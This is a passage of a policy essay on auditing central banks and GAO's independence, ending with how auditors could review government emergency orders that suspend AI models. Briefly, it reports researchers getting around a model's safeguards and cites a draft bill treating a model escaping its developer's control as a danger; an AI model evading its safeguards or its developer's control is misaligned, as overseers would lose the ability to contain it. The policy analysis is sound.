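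The review did lead to more openness. The Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) compares the Bank's forecasts with alternatives that use only the data available at the time. It finds that none of the alternatives would have done better over the past decade, and that higher energy prices explain about half of the largest inflation error. But it also reports that after 2022 the Bank's medium-term forecasts for inflation and wages "proved repeatedly too low", and that outside shocks cannot fully explain this. Taylor's *Central reservations* points out that in April 2026 the Bank went further than Bernanke had recommended and published a set of scenarios without a central forecast.

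### The European Central Bank's dispute with its auditors

The European Central Bank (ECB) sets interest rates for the euro area and supervises its largest banks. The European Court of Auditors, the EU's audit office, audits the ECB, but the EU treaties limit these audits to the "operational efficiency" of the bank's management.

The two institutions have disagreed about what that phrase covers. When the auditors studied the Greek bailouts, they tried to examine the ECB's role. The ECB challenged the attempt and withheld some of the information, citing banking confidentiality, according to Protothema's *ECB denies EU auditors access to information on Greek bailouts* (2017).

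The dispute then spread to bank supervision. In January 2019 the auditors said the ECB had denied them crucial documents three times, and asked the European Parliament and EU governments to intervene. "We are not seeking to audit monetary policy," their president, Klaus-Heiner Lehne, said in Bloomberg's *EU Auditors Up Ante in Fight With ECB Over Document Access* (2019). He argued they needed the supervision files because bank failures could cost the public money.

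That August the two sides reached an agreement. The auditors can now get all the documents they need to audit bank supervision, but they must read sensitive material about particular banks at the ECB's offices. The agreement covers only supervision (ECB 2019), so it would not settle another dispute like the one over Greece.

The auditors used their new access to study how the ECB supervised banks' credit risk. They found that supervisors applied their rules inconsistently, took too long over capital decisions and were too lenient with the riskiest lenders, according to Cyprus Mail's *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk* (2023). In its reply, the ECB (2023) conceded that it could have used its powers differently but called its approach the most efficient and effective, citing a fall in bad loans.

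This was partly an argument about how tough supervisors should be, which is a question of merits. The treaty's wording has kept the auditors away from interest rates, but "operational efficiency" has not separated process from merits well in the work they do audit.

### Sweden's outside evaluations

The Swedish parliament, the Riksdag, has looked abroad for ways to review its central bank, the Riksbank. EPTA's *Overview with international examples of monitoring and evaluation of central banks* covers Britain, Norway, the Czech Republic, Canada and the EU, where lawmakers commonly question central bank governors at hearings. Swedish lawmakers do this too, but the Riksdag also pays economists to evaluate monetary policy.

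The Riksdag's Committee on Finance has commissioned five long-term evaluations of monetary policy. Karnit Flug and Patrick Honohan, former heads of the central banks of Israel and Ireland, wrote the fourth, on 2015–2020, according to the Riksdag's *The Committee on Finance's monetary policy evaluations*. For the fifth, the committee chose Carolyn Wilkins, a former deputy governor of the Bank of Canada, and Morten Ravn, a professor at University College London. They began after June 2024 and delivered their report, which covers 2015–2024, in January 2026.

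To get quicker answers, the committee has also commissioned yearly evaluations from a research center at Stockholm University, beginning with policy in 2022 (described in Stockholm University's *Evaluations of Sweden's monetary policy*). The first, published in May 2023, concluded that the Riksbank should have raised its interest rate in February 2022 and begun selling securities early that year, according to Stockholm University's *Report on the Swedish national bank (Riksbanken)*. The Riksbank did not raise the rate until the end of April. This is very close to the kind of opinion on a rate decision that Bernanke warned Congress about, and it appeared only 15 months after the February decision.

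The researchers try to avoid hindsight. One of the evaluators of 2025 policy told a Riksdag hearing that they study what the Riksbank knew at each meeting and ask what policy would have been reasonable given only that information. The committee accepts that this approach has limits. Monetary policy takes time to work, so the 2025 decisions can be fully evaluated only in later years, according to a Riksdag report. The long-term evaluations help by revisiting those decisions once more is known.

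The financial audit is separate from all of this. The Riksdag (2026) dealt with the audit of the Riksbank's 2025 accounts in a different committee report.

The Riksbank sometimes disputes evaluations of its policy. After Flug and Honohan's evaluation, it defended its pandemic bond purchases, saying that completing them had been important for its credibility. It accepted more of the latest evaluation, and in its formal reply, *Yttrande angående Utvärdering av Sveriges penningpolitik 2015–2024* (2026), it agreed with many of the recommendations. In a presentation, *Evaluation of monetary policy 2015–2024* (2026), the Riksbank's governor, Thedéen, promised a more structured approach to unconventional policies, with a high threshold for buying assets and clearer reporting of the costs. Levin and Skinner want the Fed to do something similar.

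### Australia's 2023 review

Wilkins had previously evaluated the Reserve Bank of Australia, according to the Riksdag's *Evaluation of the Riksbank's monetary policy 2015–2024*. The Australian treasurer, Jim Chalmers, announced that review in July 2022. The Reserve Bank was unpopular at the time because it had suggested during the pandemic that interest rates would probably stay near zero until 2024, but started raising them in May 2022.

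Wilkins worked with Renée Fry-McKibbin, an economist, and Gordon de Brouwer, a senior public servant. Their terms of reference covered the Reserve Bank's performance as well as its governance, so they could assess past decisions, including some that were less than a year old. They looked at why inflation had stayed below target for years before the pandemic, and at the bank's emergency policies during it. The government published their 51 recommendations in April 2023 and agreed with all of them in principle.

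Many of the changes came quickly. In 2024 the Reserve Bank cut its interest-rate meetings from eleven a year to eight and began holding a press conference after each one. Since March 2025 a specialist board has set interest rates, while a separate board oversees how the bank is run. The new rate-setting board also publishes its vote counts, without names, so disagreements that previously stayed private are now public. In July 2025, for example, it voted 6–3 to leave rates unchanged.

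### Experts, timing and the financial audit

The table compares these arrangements.

| Review | Who commissions it | Who carries it out | How long after the decisions | Does it judge merits? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British NAO examinations | The NAO, after consulting the Bank | NAO staff | Varies | Only after the Bank has used its powers over a failing firm | Reports mostly on administration |
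| Bank of England's study of bond purchases | The Bank's Court | The Bank's evaluation office | About 4 to 12 years | Partly | A promise to explain the policy better |
| Bernanke review | The Bank's Court | A former Fed chair | Up to about 9 years for the forecasts it compared | No | New forecast evaluations and greater use of scenarios |
| EU audits of the ECB | The Court of Auditors | Its own staff | Varies | Not for monetary policy; partly for bank supervision | The ECB defended its approach to supervision |
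| Swedish yearly evaluations | A parliamentary committee | University researchers | About 5 to 16 months | Yes | Material for the committee's own evaluation |
| Swedish long-term evaluations | A parliamentary committee | Two outside economists | About 1 to 11 years for the latest | Yes | Plans for clearer rules on bond purchases |
| Australian review | The treasurer | A panel of three | From less than a year | Yes | A new rate-setting board and published votes |

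Outsiders who judge the merits of monetary policy, as in Sweden and Australia, are experts who review many decisions together and work separately from the financial auditors. They sometimes review decisions soon after they are made. Sweden's yearly reports cover very recent decisions, and the Australian panel began work two months after interest rates started to rise.

Sweden reviews its central bank on a fixed timetable, which gives the bank some of the protection that a long delay before each review would. Australia's central bank had no such protection, because a minister ordered a single review while the bank was under heavy criticism.

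The British rule on failing banks is a different kind of exception to the pattern, because it lets an ordinary auditor judge the merits of one event, possibly quite soon afterwards. Parliament seems to have decided that using drastic powers on a particular firm needs closer scrutiny than setting interest rates. The Fed's emergency lending falls somewhere between these two kinds of action.

### Independence and gentle reviewers

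There is no clear evidence that any of these reviews weakened a central bank's independence. In Sweden, officials and economists describe evaluation as a condition of independence. The economist Lars Calmfors argued this at the hearing on the latest long-term report (Calmfors (2026), in *Utvärdering av Riksbankens penningpolitik 2015–24*), where the Riksbank's governor also said that independence "must be balanced with evaluations".

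That is only weak evidence, since a governor is unlikely to attack parliament's evaluations in front of the committee that commissions them. Evidence that investors did not expect higher inflation after a critical report would be more convincing. Sweden is also an easy case, because its constitution protects the Riksbank and, according to the Riksdag report, members of all eight parties in parliament took part in the committee's decision on the latest evaluation. The same kind of review could be more dangerous in a country whose president is trying to remove a central bank official.

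Australia's experience is more ambiguous. Three months after the review came out, Chalmers decided not to reappoint the governor, Philip Lowe, whose term was ending. Lowe had already lost a lot of public support over the 2024 guidance, so the review was probably not the main reason, but it may have made the decision easier to defend. But the panel had also recommended abolishing the treasurer's old power to overrule the Reserve Bank on interest rates. Parliament kept the power, so the reviewers wanted more independence for the bank here than the politicians did.

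The evidence that reviews can be too gentle is stronger, at least for Britain. The Bank of England's Court chose the subject and limits of the Bernanke review, whereas the Swedish committee got a plain verdict because it asked outsiders for one. Even in Sweden, the long-term report was fairly kind. Calmfors agreed with its main conclusion, that the Riksbank compares well with other central banks, but said there was a lot to discuss. The Swedish bankers' association supported most of the report's recommendations but thought some could have been clearer (Bankföreningen's *Utvärdering av Riksbankens penningpolitik 2015–2024* (2026)).

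Former central bankers may be inclined to sympathize with people doing their old job, but few others know the work as well. Sweden's first yearly report, written by university researchers, was blunter about 2022, but it covered a single bad year rather than a decade.

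## Who appoints and directs the auditor

In November 2026, President Trump nominated one of his own budget officials to run GAO, which made it less safe to assume that the agency is neutral. Both sides of the debate over a full audit make that assumption. Supporters want an outside opinion on the Fed that people will trust, and Fed officials fear a critical GAO report on interest rates partly because the public would trust it.

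### What keeps GAO neutral

The Comptroller General serves a single 15-year term, longer than any presidency, and so doesn't have to seek reappointment. The president nominates the Comptroller General and the Senate confirms the nominee, but a 1980 law also gives Congress a role before the nomination. When the post falls vacant, a commission of ten congressional leaders must recommend at least three people, according to GAO's *Acting U.S. Comptroller General*. The president can ask for more names and typically nominates someone the commission has recommended.

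A party that controls both chambers of Congress normally has six of the commission's ten seats. The members are the Speaker of the House, the president pro tempore of the Senate, the majority and minority leaders of each chamber, and the senior member from each party on two committees. *Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reports that the members failed to agree on the last two occasions, so each party sent the president its own list. President Clinton had a third list, and he chose David Walker, who was on all three. The protection against a partisan choice seems to have come from the custom of looking for someone both parties could accept, rather than from the commission's makeup.

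The president cannot fire the Comptroller General, but Congress can remove one by impeachment or by a joint resolution for a cause listed in the law, such as inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance (Goldsmith 2026, *Is the Eric Ueland Nomination for Comptroller General a Threat to Congress?*). The president can veto a joint resolution, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Conviction after an impeachment also takes two-thirds of the Senate. So Congress would find it very hard to remove a Comptroller General whom the president's party wanted to keep.

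Congress has more power over GAO's budget. In June 2025 the House Appropriations Committee approved a bill to cut it from $811 million to $415.4 million, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 29 No. 26*. Congress eventually kept the funding roughly level. Congress could not threaten the Fed in the same way, so in this respect GAO is less independent than the central bank it audits.

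### Why GAO can only recommend

The Supreme Court decided *Bowsher v. Synar* in 1986 based on the rule on removal. Bowsher was Comptroller General, and Mike Synar was an Oklahoma congressman who challenged a new law that set a maximum federal deficit for each year. If the deficit was forecast to exceed that limit, the Comptroller General had to report how much to cut from each program, and the president had to order exactly those cuts.

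The Court struck down this arrangement seven to two. The majority reasoned that deciding on the cuts meant carrying out the law, which is the executive branch's job. An officer whom Congress can remove is likely to obey Congress, so the law in effect let Congress control how the law was carried out.

Justice Byron White dissented, pointing out that Congress could remove the Comptroller General only for a listed cause, and only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, so the Comptroller General was hardly subservient to Congress. White's description of how removal works in practice seems more realistic, since no Congress has ever removed a Comptroller General.

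Under the ruling, Congress could not simply give GAO the power to change an interest rate or cancel an emergency loan, but GAO can still investigate. The White House budget office now argues that GAO has no authority over the executive branch because GAO belongs to the legislative branch. That argument goes well beyond what the Court decided.

### When officials refuse to hand over records

*Walker v. Cheney* (2002) exposed another weakness. Two House Democrats had asked GAO to investigate the energy task force led by Vice President Dick Cheney. GAO asked whom the task force had met and what it had cost. Cheney withheld much of this information, and Comptroller General David Walker sued.

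A federal district judge dismissed the case without deciding whether GAO was entitled to the records. The judge held that Walker had suffered no personal injury and that any harm to Congress was too vague, especially because neither chamber had authorized the lawsuit and no committee had issued a subpoena. GAO did not appeal.

In 2017 Congress passed a law that expressly authorizes GAO to sue for agency records. That answers part of the judge's objection, but a court could still find that the Comptroller General lacks standing under the Constitution. GAO's access to the Fed's files therefore depends a good deal on the Fed's cooperation. The Fed cooperated with the audits of its crisis lending, but it might not if GAO asked for the record of last week's interest-rate debate.

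### Who can ask for an audit

GAO does most of its work because a law requires it or a congressional committee asks for it. Its published rules, the *Congressional Protocols*, put legal mandates first, followed by requests from congressional leaders and committee heads. Requests from individual members come last, and GAO seldom has the staff to take them on.

Bernanke's nightmare scenario, in which one annoyed committee member sends GAO to investigate a rate increase, is therefore less likely than it sounds if the member is junior. But the protocols give a committee's senior minority member the same priority as its chair, so a single senior legislator from either party could probably start an audit of monetary policy if Congress repealed the exclusion.

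GAO decides how to do an audit, when to start it and how many people to assign. The legislator who requested it does not control the findings but can ask GAO to hold back the finished report for up to 30 days. The Fed normally sets interest rates eight times a year, so this delay is often long enough for the legislator to choose whether the report comes out before or after a rate decision.

The Comptroller General can also start work without a request. This power is useful when Congress would prefer not to look into a subject, but it makes the choice of Comptroller General more important.

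### The nomination of Eric Ueland

Gene Dodaro's term as Comptroller General, the head of GAO, ended in December 2025. By law, an outgoing Comptroller General who has no deputy chooses an acting successor from GAO's staff, so the president cannot appoint one. Dodaro chose Orice Williams Brown, who had been GAO's contact for the 2011 audit of the Fed and had testified about it to Congress. She joined GAO's financial markets team in 2005 and led it from 2011 to 2017, according to Roll Call's *GAO chief's pending exit tees up battle for a successor*.

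Brown took over during a fight about federal spending. GAO has repeatedly found that the Trump administration broke a 1974 law by withholding money Congress had told it to spend. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, has called GAO "hyper partisan" and said it shouldn't exist. According to *Trump Nominates a Loyalist to Key Watchdog Role* (Rosenberg, 2026), the Comptroller General can sue to release the money, and a 2025 Supreme Court ruling suggested that perhaps nobody else can. GAO has not yet sued, although members of both parties have urged it to.

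Senator Rand Paul, the sponsor of the Senate's full-audit bill, sits on the commission and chairs the committee that considers nominees for the post. On November 11, eight days after Republicans lost control of Congress in the midterm elections, his committee's staff asked some Democratic offices to suggest candidates by 8 a.m. the next day. Trump nominated Eric Ueland, one of Vought's deputies, on November 16.

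Paul answered complaints by saying that Democrats had known about the vacancy "for months and months and months" and that each party had sent its own list the last time. The parties did send separate lists in 2010, but only after the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates, whereas this time it never met.

Dodaro and Walker, the two previous heads of GAO, wrote in *Fortune* that the law requires the commission to produce a list. FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO* (2026) also reports a letter in which 540 former employees warned that GAO could keep doing rigorous work and still lose the credibility that makes it useful.

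Ueland told Paul's committee on November 19 that he would not be "a stooge" or "a lackey". He said, "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *‘I’m not here as a plant.’*), and added that he had hardly discussed his interest in the job with Vought. His assurances persuaded at least one Republican skeptic, John Curtis of Utah, who promised to use his oversight powers to make sure Ueland kept his word (Talking Points Memo, *Curtis Is Convinced Vought’s Top Deputy Will Uphold GAO’s ‘Independence’*).

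In Ueland's favor, he knows Congress well from many years as a Senate aide, and Trump could not fire him if he turned against the White House. But Congress would struggle to remove him too, so Curtis could do little if Ueland broke his promises. In written answers to the Senate in 2025, Ueland also supported Trump's position on withholding funds.

Even if Ueland meant every word, he would be reviewing the work of an office he had helped to run. GAO's auditing standards treat that as a threat to an auditor's independence. *Trump's Last-Minute Scramble Sparks GOP Fury* (Palmer, 2026) cites a *New York Times* report that GAO has about two dozen inquiries under way into the administration's spending. Ueland could recuse himself from those, but he would then have no part in some of GAO's most important work.

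Paul's committee approved the nomination on December 1 by 8 votes to 7, with every Democrat voting against it. Senate leaders then left Ueland out of a group of nominees they hope to confirm together by the end of the year, because Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, objected. Tillis had earlier doubted that Ueland could withstand pressure from the people who chose him. By December 2 he was saying the problem was the selection process, not Ueland (Political Wire's *Thom Tillis Confirms He’ll Keep Blocking Nominee* (2026)). Two days later he was still refusing to let the Senate speed up the nomination, according to Raw Story's *Trump snubbed again as outgoing GOP senator stalls 'nuclear' rush* (2026).

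As of December 5 the nomination is still pending, but confirmation is in doubt. The Republican leader, John Thune, has acknowledged that a separate vote would be hard to schedule (Anderson 2026, *GAO Watchdog*). If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends in early January, Trump will have to make a new nomination to a Senate controlled by Democrats. Their leader, Chuck Schumer, has promised a "bipartisan process" (Heckman 2026, *Trump’s pick to run GAO faces confirmation hurdles in lame-duck Congress*).

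The dispute has been mostly about spending, and there is no sign that Paul was thinking about the Fed. Still, his bill would let the next Comptroller General, who could serve for up to 15 years, examine interest-rate decisions. He also helped bypass the commission meant to make that person acceptable to both parties.

### The Fed's inspector general

The Fed's other main public auditor has the opposite problem, because the chair of the Board of Governors appoints the inspector general.

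| | Comptroller General | Fed's inspector general | Inspector general of a cabinet department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the appointment? | The president, with Senate confirmation | The chair of the Board | The president, with Senate confirmation |
| How long is the term? | 15 years, once only | No fixed term | No fixed term |
| Who can remove the auditor? | Congress | The Board, if two-thirds of its members agree | The president, after giving Congress 30 days' notice |
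| Can the head of the audited body block an audit? | No | Yes, if it needs access to sensitive policy deliberations | In a few departments, including the Treasury |

In June 2025 Powell appointed Michael Horowitz, who had been the Justice Department's inspector general under presidents of both parties. The next month Powell asked Horowitz to look into the headquarters renovation. It looks bad for the head of an agency to choose the person who investigates its most embarrassing project. The report was still critical of the Board, although Powell was no longer chair when it came out.

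Senators Rick Scott, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, have proposed that the president appoint the Fed's inspector general instead. That would make the office more independent of the Fed but much less independent of the White House. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed about 17 presidentially appointed inspectors general without giving Congress the required notice. If Congress wants an inspector general whom neither the Fed nor the president controls, it would do better to copy the Comptroller General's fixed term and removal rules.

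### A full audit in partisan hands

If a full-audit bill had become law, a Comptroller General who wanted to help a president demanding lower interest rates could have GAO start an audit without waiting for a legislator to ask. GAO could begin a few days after a rate increase and publish a critical report before a later Fed meeting.

A partisan Comptroller General could also do harm by choosing not to investigate. Goldsmith points out that the Comptroller General decides which investigations get resources. If the White House was pressing the Fed to cut rates, GAO might never examine contacts between the two. Outsiders may not notice that a report is missing, though they can check a biased one against the evidence.

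There are limits to what GAO's head could do alone. GAO has some 3,000 employees, and experienced auditors might resign or complain publicly if their head distorted the evidence. GAO also normally prints an agency's reply with its findings. If people saw GAO as partisan, its criticism would lose much of its authority, but it would keep its access to confidential material and its control over timing.

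This is a fairly strong argument for keeping some limit on policy audits, because a legal limit still applies when the wrong person is appointed. It is a weaker argument for the present exclusion, which restricts good and bad auditors equally.

To improve the appointment process, Congress could choose the Comptroller General without the president, much as its leaders appoint the director of the Congressional Budget Office. But GAO would then probably lose its power to sue over withheld funds, because the Supreme Court has held that officers whom Congress appoints cannot enforce the law in court. The Senate could instead require 60 votes for confirmation, which would usually force a compromise. However, a future majority could drop that rule, and a vacancy might last for years.

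Limits on the audits look more dependable. A long delay would bind even a partisan Comptroller General, and a fixed timetable would make it harder to ignore an awkward subject. Congress could also have GAO collect the evidence and check the controls, while outside economists chosen by both parties judge the policy, as Sweden's evaluators do. The economists would need their own right to see the evidence, because a partisan Comptroller General could still be slow to hand it over.

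## Auditing an AI overseer's emergency orders

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department made Anthropic, a leading AI company, suspend two of its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The suspension lasted more than two weeks, according to The News International's *US lifts export ban on Anthropic's powerful Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Congress had not created an emergency power over AI models, so the department used export controls, telling Anthropic in a letter that it needed export licenses for the models. Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, calls this the first time the government had applied such controls directly to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing its national security concerns, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos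 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

Accounts differ on the reason for the restrictions. Mills writes that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, writes that the restrictions came after the Pentagon called Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that the government never explained them. The department may have had a good but undisclosed reason, or it may have been punishing a company that had annoyed another part of the government.

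A court would have trouble finding out, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these decisions from arbitrary-and-capricious review. GAO is in a better position because it can already audit the Commerce Department's programs, and nothing like the monetary policy exclusion protects decisions about AI. GAO would need a new law to judge the Fed's monetary policy, but it could judge the policy of an AI overseer inside an ordinary department unless Congress passed a law to stop it.

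### Proposed powers to stop a model

Several proposals would give the government a clearer emergency power.

| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | The Secretary of Commerce | If the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| SAFE AI Act | The Secretary of Commerce | If the model poses a serious and immediate danger |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Before release, by refusing approval |
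| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security | If the system could cause catastrophic harm |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The federal government | If certain dangers pose an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the first three bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest because it would put government evaluators inside AI companies and require models to meet government safety standards. The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff announced on December 3 (Targeted News Service), would require a license for advanced models. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.

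Their comparison covers licensing, liability and the pace of AI development, but not who would check an emergency order afterwards. The SAFE AI Act's sponsors have also said little about this. In the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), they promise "due process" and "targeted emergency authority" but don't explain how a company could challenge an order.

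The timing of the SAFE AI Act could also make auditing harder. The Secretary's power to halt models would take effect almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. If the first orders came before the safety standards, an auditor would have no published rule to check those orders against.

The AI Kill Switch Act would also require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most advanced models, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026). California officials have recommended giving the state the power to order an immediate shutdown. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that neither the California proposal nor the SAFE AI outline defines what evidence would justify using the power.

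Anthropic's draft is more specific. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A narrow list makes it easier to audit whether an order was lawful, but it may also stop the government from acting on a danger nobody thought to list. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft could make blocking a dangerous model legally harder than it is today.

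The EU AI Act of 2024 already gives the European Commission a power of this kind. The Commission can ask the developer of a general-purpose model to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and can fine a developer that refuses. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, so the procedure seems better suited to a dispute lasting months than to an emergency. EU judges can review the Commission's decisions. The European Court of Auditors can also audit the Commission, free of the treaty limit that has kept it from auditing the European Central Bank's interest-rate decisions.

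### What the FRONTIER Act would make officials write down

The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the Secretary to justify an order, but in an emergency it would allow a provisional order based on a preliminary judgment, before a technical assessment is finished. The company would get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The order would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could not simply issue another one on the same facts.

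A final order would need a written finding with the evidence and the main reasons. If the Secretary had published methods for assessing the danger, staff would have to apply them first. Every order would have to state the conditions for lifting it.

According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a final order would expire after 90 days, and the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. The company could then go to the federal courts in Washington. Congress would receive every order and a report twice a year on how the Secretary had used the power.

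This is far better than an unexplained letter. It would also have prevented some of the Fed's worst record-keeping gaps in 2008, when the Board could not produce a document explaining why it had chosen four particular dealers to help.

The main weakness is the definition of the danger. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. An imminent catastrophic risk is "a present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this definition requires the risk to exist now but allows the disaster to be years away. An auditor could therefore almost never find an order unlawful for lack of urgency. Congress could fix this by requiring a real chance of harm within a stated period, such as 90 days.

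The Secretary would also face few internal checks. The bill creates an Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary must consult but can overrule. The Secretary would appoint this official without Senate confirmation, as the LessWrong forum post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out.

The bill would have GAO report every year on the market for independent verification organizations, the licensed bodies that would assess the largest developers, and on whether those bodies were independent of the industry. The summary mentions no GAO audit of the emergency orders, though GAO could do one under its general powers.

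Hearings and lawsuits would leave two gaps that an audit could fill. They happen only if the company objects, and a company that needs export licenses or contracts from the same government may prefer to negotiate. They also cover only orders the Secretary issues, since no developer will sue because its model was not restricted. If the overseer had good evidence of a danger and did nothing, probably only an auditor would find out.

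The bill, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees in July (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)) and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it. Representative Lori Trahan has since released a revised version that would still let the government block dangerous models, so the details may change.

### A 14-day suspension

In a hypothetical case, an outside evaluator tells an AI overseer on a Friday that a newly released model gave usable help with part of a biological weapon in 6 of 20 trials. Officials estimate a 30 percent chance that the model really has this ability. That evening, without warning the company, they suspend the model for 14 days. On day 9, specialists who have reread the answers report that only one of the six would have worked, and that the information in it was already public. The overseer keeps the suspension in place for the full 14 days.

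Suppose the suspension costs the company and its customers $20 million a day, or $280 million in total. Officials think that if the model has the ability, there is a 2 percent chance that someone will use it during those 14 days in an attack that costs $100 billion. The expected harm from leaving the model available is:

0.30 × 0.02 × $100 billion = $0.6 billion

On these figures the order was worth making, even though the model turned out to be harmless. It would have been worth making at any chance above 14 percent that the model had the ability, because $280 million is 14 percent of the $2 billion in harm expected if it did.

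That result depends heavily on the 2 percent figure, which is close to a guess. If the figure were 0.5 percent, the order would be worth making only if officials were at least 56 percent sure about the model. A reviewer might learn more by asking where the 2 percent came from than by rereading the test results.

Here are eleven questions that someone could ask about the order.

| Question | Who should answer it | What the overseer must record at the time |
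|---|---|---|
| Did the overseer have the legal power to issue the order? | Auditor | The legal ground and who approved the order |
| Did officials set out their reasons before they acted? | Auditor | A dated statement of the evidence and reasons, with any objections from staff |
| Was there really no time to warn the company? | Auditor | When the evidence arrived, and why a warning would have been too slow or too dangerous |
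| Did anyone involved stand to gain? | Auditor | Officials' and evaluators' financial interests |
| Was the stated reason the real one? | Auditor | Every test of the model, and all contacts about the company with politicians and rivals |
| Did the overseer treat similar models alike? | Auditor, with technical advice | Results for comparable models, and why the overseer left them alone |
| Did the order actually stop the model? | Auditor | The company's confirmation and access logs |
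| Did the order end when it should have? | Auditor | The conditions for lifting it, and the date of each new piece of evidence |
| Were the tests sound by the standards of the time? | Auditor, with technical advice | Methods, full results and known weaknesses |
| Was suspension a reasonable choice on what officials knew? | Auditor, with technical advice | Probability estimates and the alternatives considered |
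| Was the order right? | A later expert review | All of the above |

The clearest fault an auditor would find in this case is that officials knew on day 9 that the evidence had collapsed but kept the model suspended for five more days, at a cost of $100 million. An auditor can establish the delay from two dates, without knowing any biology.

The weak test is harder to judge. If a second specialist could have checked 20 answers in a few hours, officials should have asked for that check on Friday. If it would have taken a week, they could reasonably have acted first and checked later. An auditor who knows only that the test was wrong is likely to underrate this difference because of hindsight bias.

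The auditor should also ask about narrower orders. The FRONTIER Act's July text allows the Secretary to restrict particular uses or users instead of a whole model. If the company could have blocked questions about biology for $1 million a day, officials need a good explanation for a full suspension, such as that users could easily get around the block. The auditor can judge whether officials had such an explanation without deciding which order it would have chosen itself.

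Officials could write most of this record in an hour or two, apart from the later entries. They should write down the probabilities before they know the outcome, because nobody can reliably reconstruct them afterwards.

### Fear of blame and harms that never happen

The best argument for keeping auditors away from the last question is that officials who expect an auditor to condemn a mistaken order may wait for better evidence before issuing one. In the invented case, keeping the model available has an expected cost of about $43 million a day, more than twice the cost of suspending it. Waiting a week for the specialists would have been a bad risk, even though it would have spared the officials an embarrassing mistake.

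But fear of blame can also push officials the other way. They will probably lose their jobs if they wait and somebody carries out an attack, because everyone will see their mistake. If they suspend a harmless model, the company loses money and complains. Officials who worry mainly about their careers might therefore issue too many orders, and an auditor who looked only at mistaken orders would partly correct that. It is hard to predict which fear would be stronger, but an auditor who also examined decisions not to act would at least avoid encouraging one mistake over the other.

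The second argument is that nobody can observe a harm that an order prevented. Even if the officials' estimates were right, the chance of an attack in those 14 days was only 0.6 percent, so the absence of an attack is almost no evidence against the order. Reviewers who started from that absence when judging the merits would condemn nearly every suspension, including the best ones.

The Fed's main argument, that politicians would use merits audits to apply pressure, applies poorly to the FRONTIER and SAFE AI bills. In both, the person who issues the order is a cabinet member whom the president can fire at any time, so there is much less independence to protect. The argument would be relevant again if Congress instead gave the power to a board whose members had long terms and protection from removal.

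### An order with perfect paperwork

An overseer could also use the power dishonestly, to punish a company that had criticized the president, help a rival, or warn the whole industry to cooperate. It could still commission a test, write a careful finding, list the alternatives and set conditions for lifting the order. Auditors who checked only whether the documents existed would find nothing wrong.

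An auditor can look directly for signs that an emergency order was given on a pretext. Letting the auditor judge the order's merits could also help, since orders given on a pretext are often bad, but it is a less direct test.

| Evidence | What would suggest a pretext |
|---|---|
| Dates | Officials discussed suspending the model before they had any test results |
| Other tests | The overseer ran many tests and reported only the one the model failed |
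| Other companies | A rival's model did just as badly and the overseer took no action |
| Contacts | Someone with a grievance against the company asked for the order |
| The ending | The overseer lifted the order after the company gave way on something unrelated |

If a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of failing any one test, and the overseer runs 20 unrelated tests, the chance of at least one failure is 64 percent. An overseer could therefore create an excuse for an emergency order by testing a model until it failed. The file has to include the tests that the model passed, so that auditors can see how many were run.

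The Supreme Court has shown that a reviewer can separate whether the evidence supports a decision from whether the official gave the real reason for it. In 2018 the Commerce Secretary, Wilbur Ross, decided to add a citizenship question to the census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce voting rights law. Emails showed that Ross had wanted the question since early in his job, and that his staff had looked for another agency to request it. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court held that the evidence could support Ross's choice, but it sent the decision back to the Commerce Department because his stated reason "seems to have been contrived".

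So a check for pretext does not need a merits review, but it does need more than the official file, because much of the evidence against Ross came from documents the department had not at first submitted. Courts allow that kind of search only when there are already strong signs of bad faith. GAO can interview officials and ask for emails without such signs, which makes it better suited to finding a well-hidden pretext.

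The suspension of Anthropic's models is an obvious candidate for such a check. An auditor could compare the date of the researchers' findings with the dates of the Pentagon's dispute with the company, and examine whether the safeguards on other companies' models were as easy to get around. No published account shows that the security concern was a pretext, and a government might well keep a real weakness secret until the company had fixed it.

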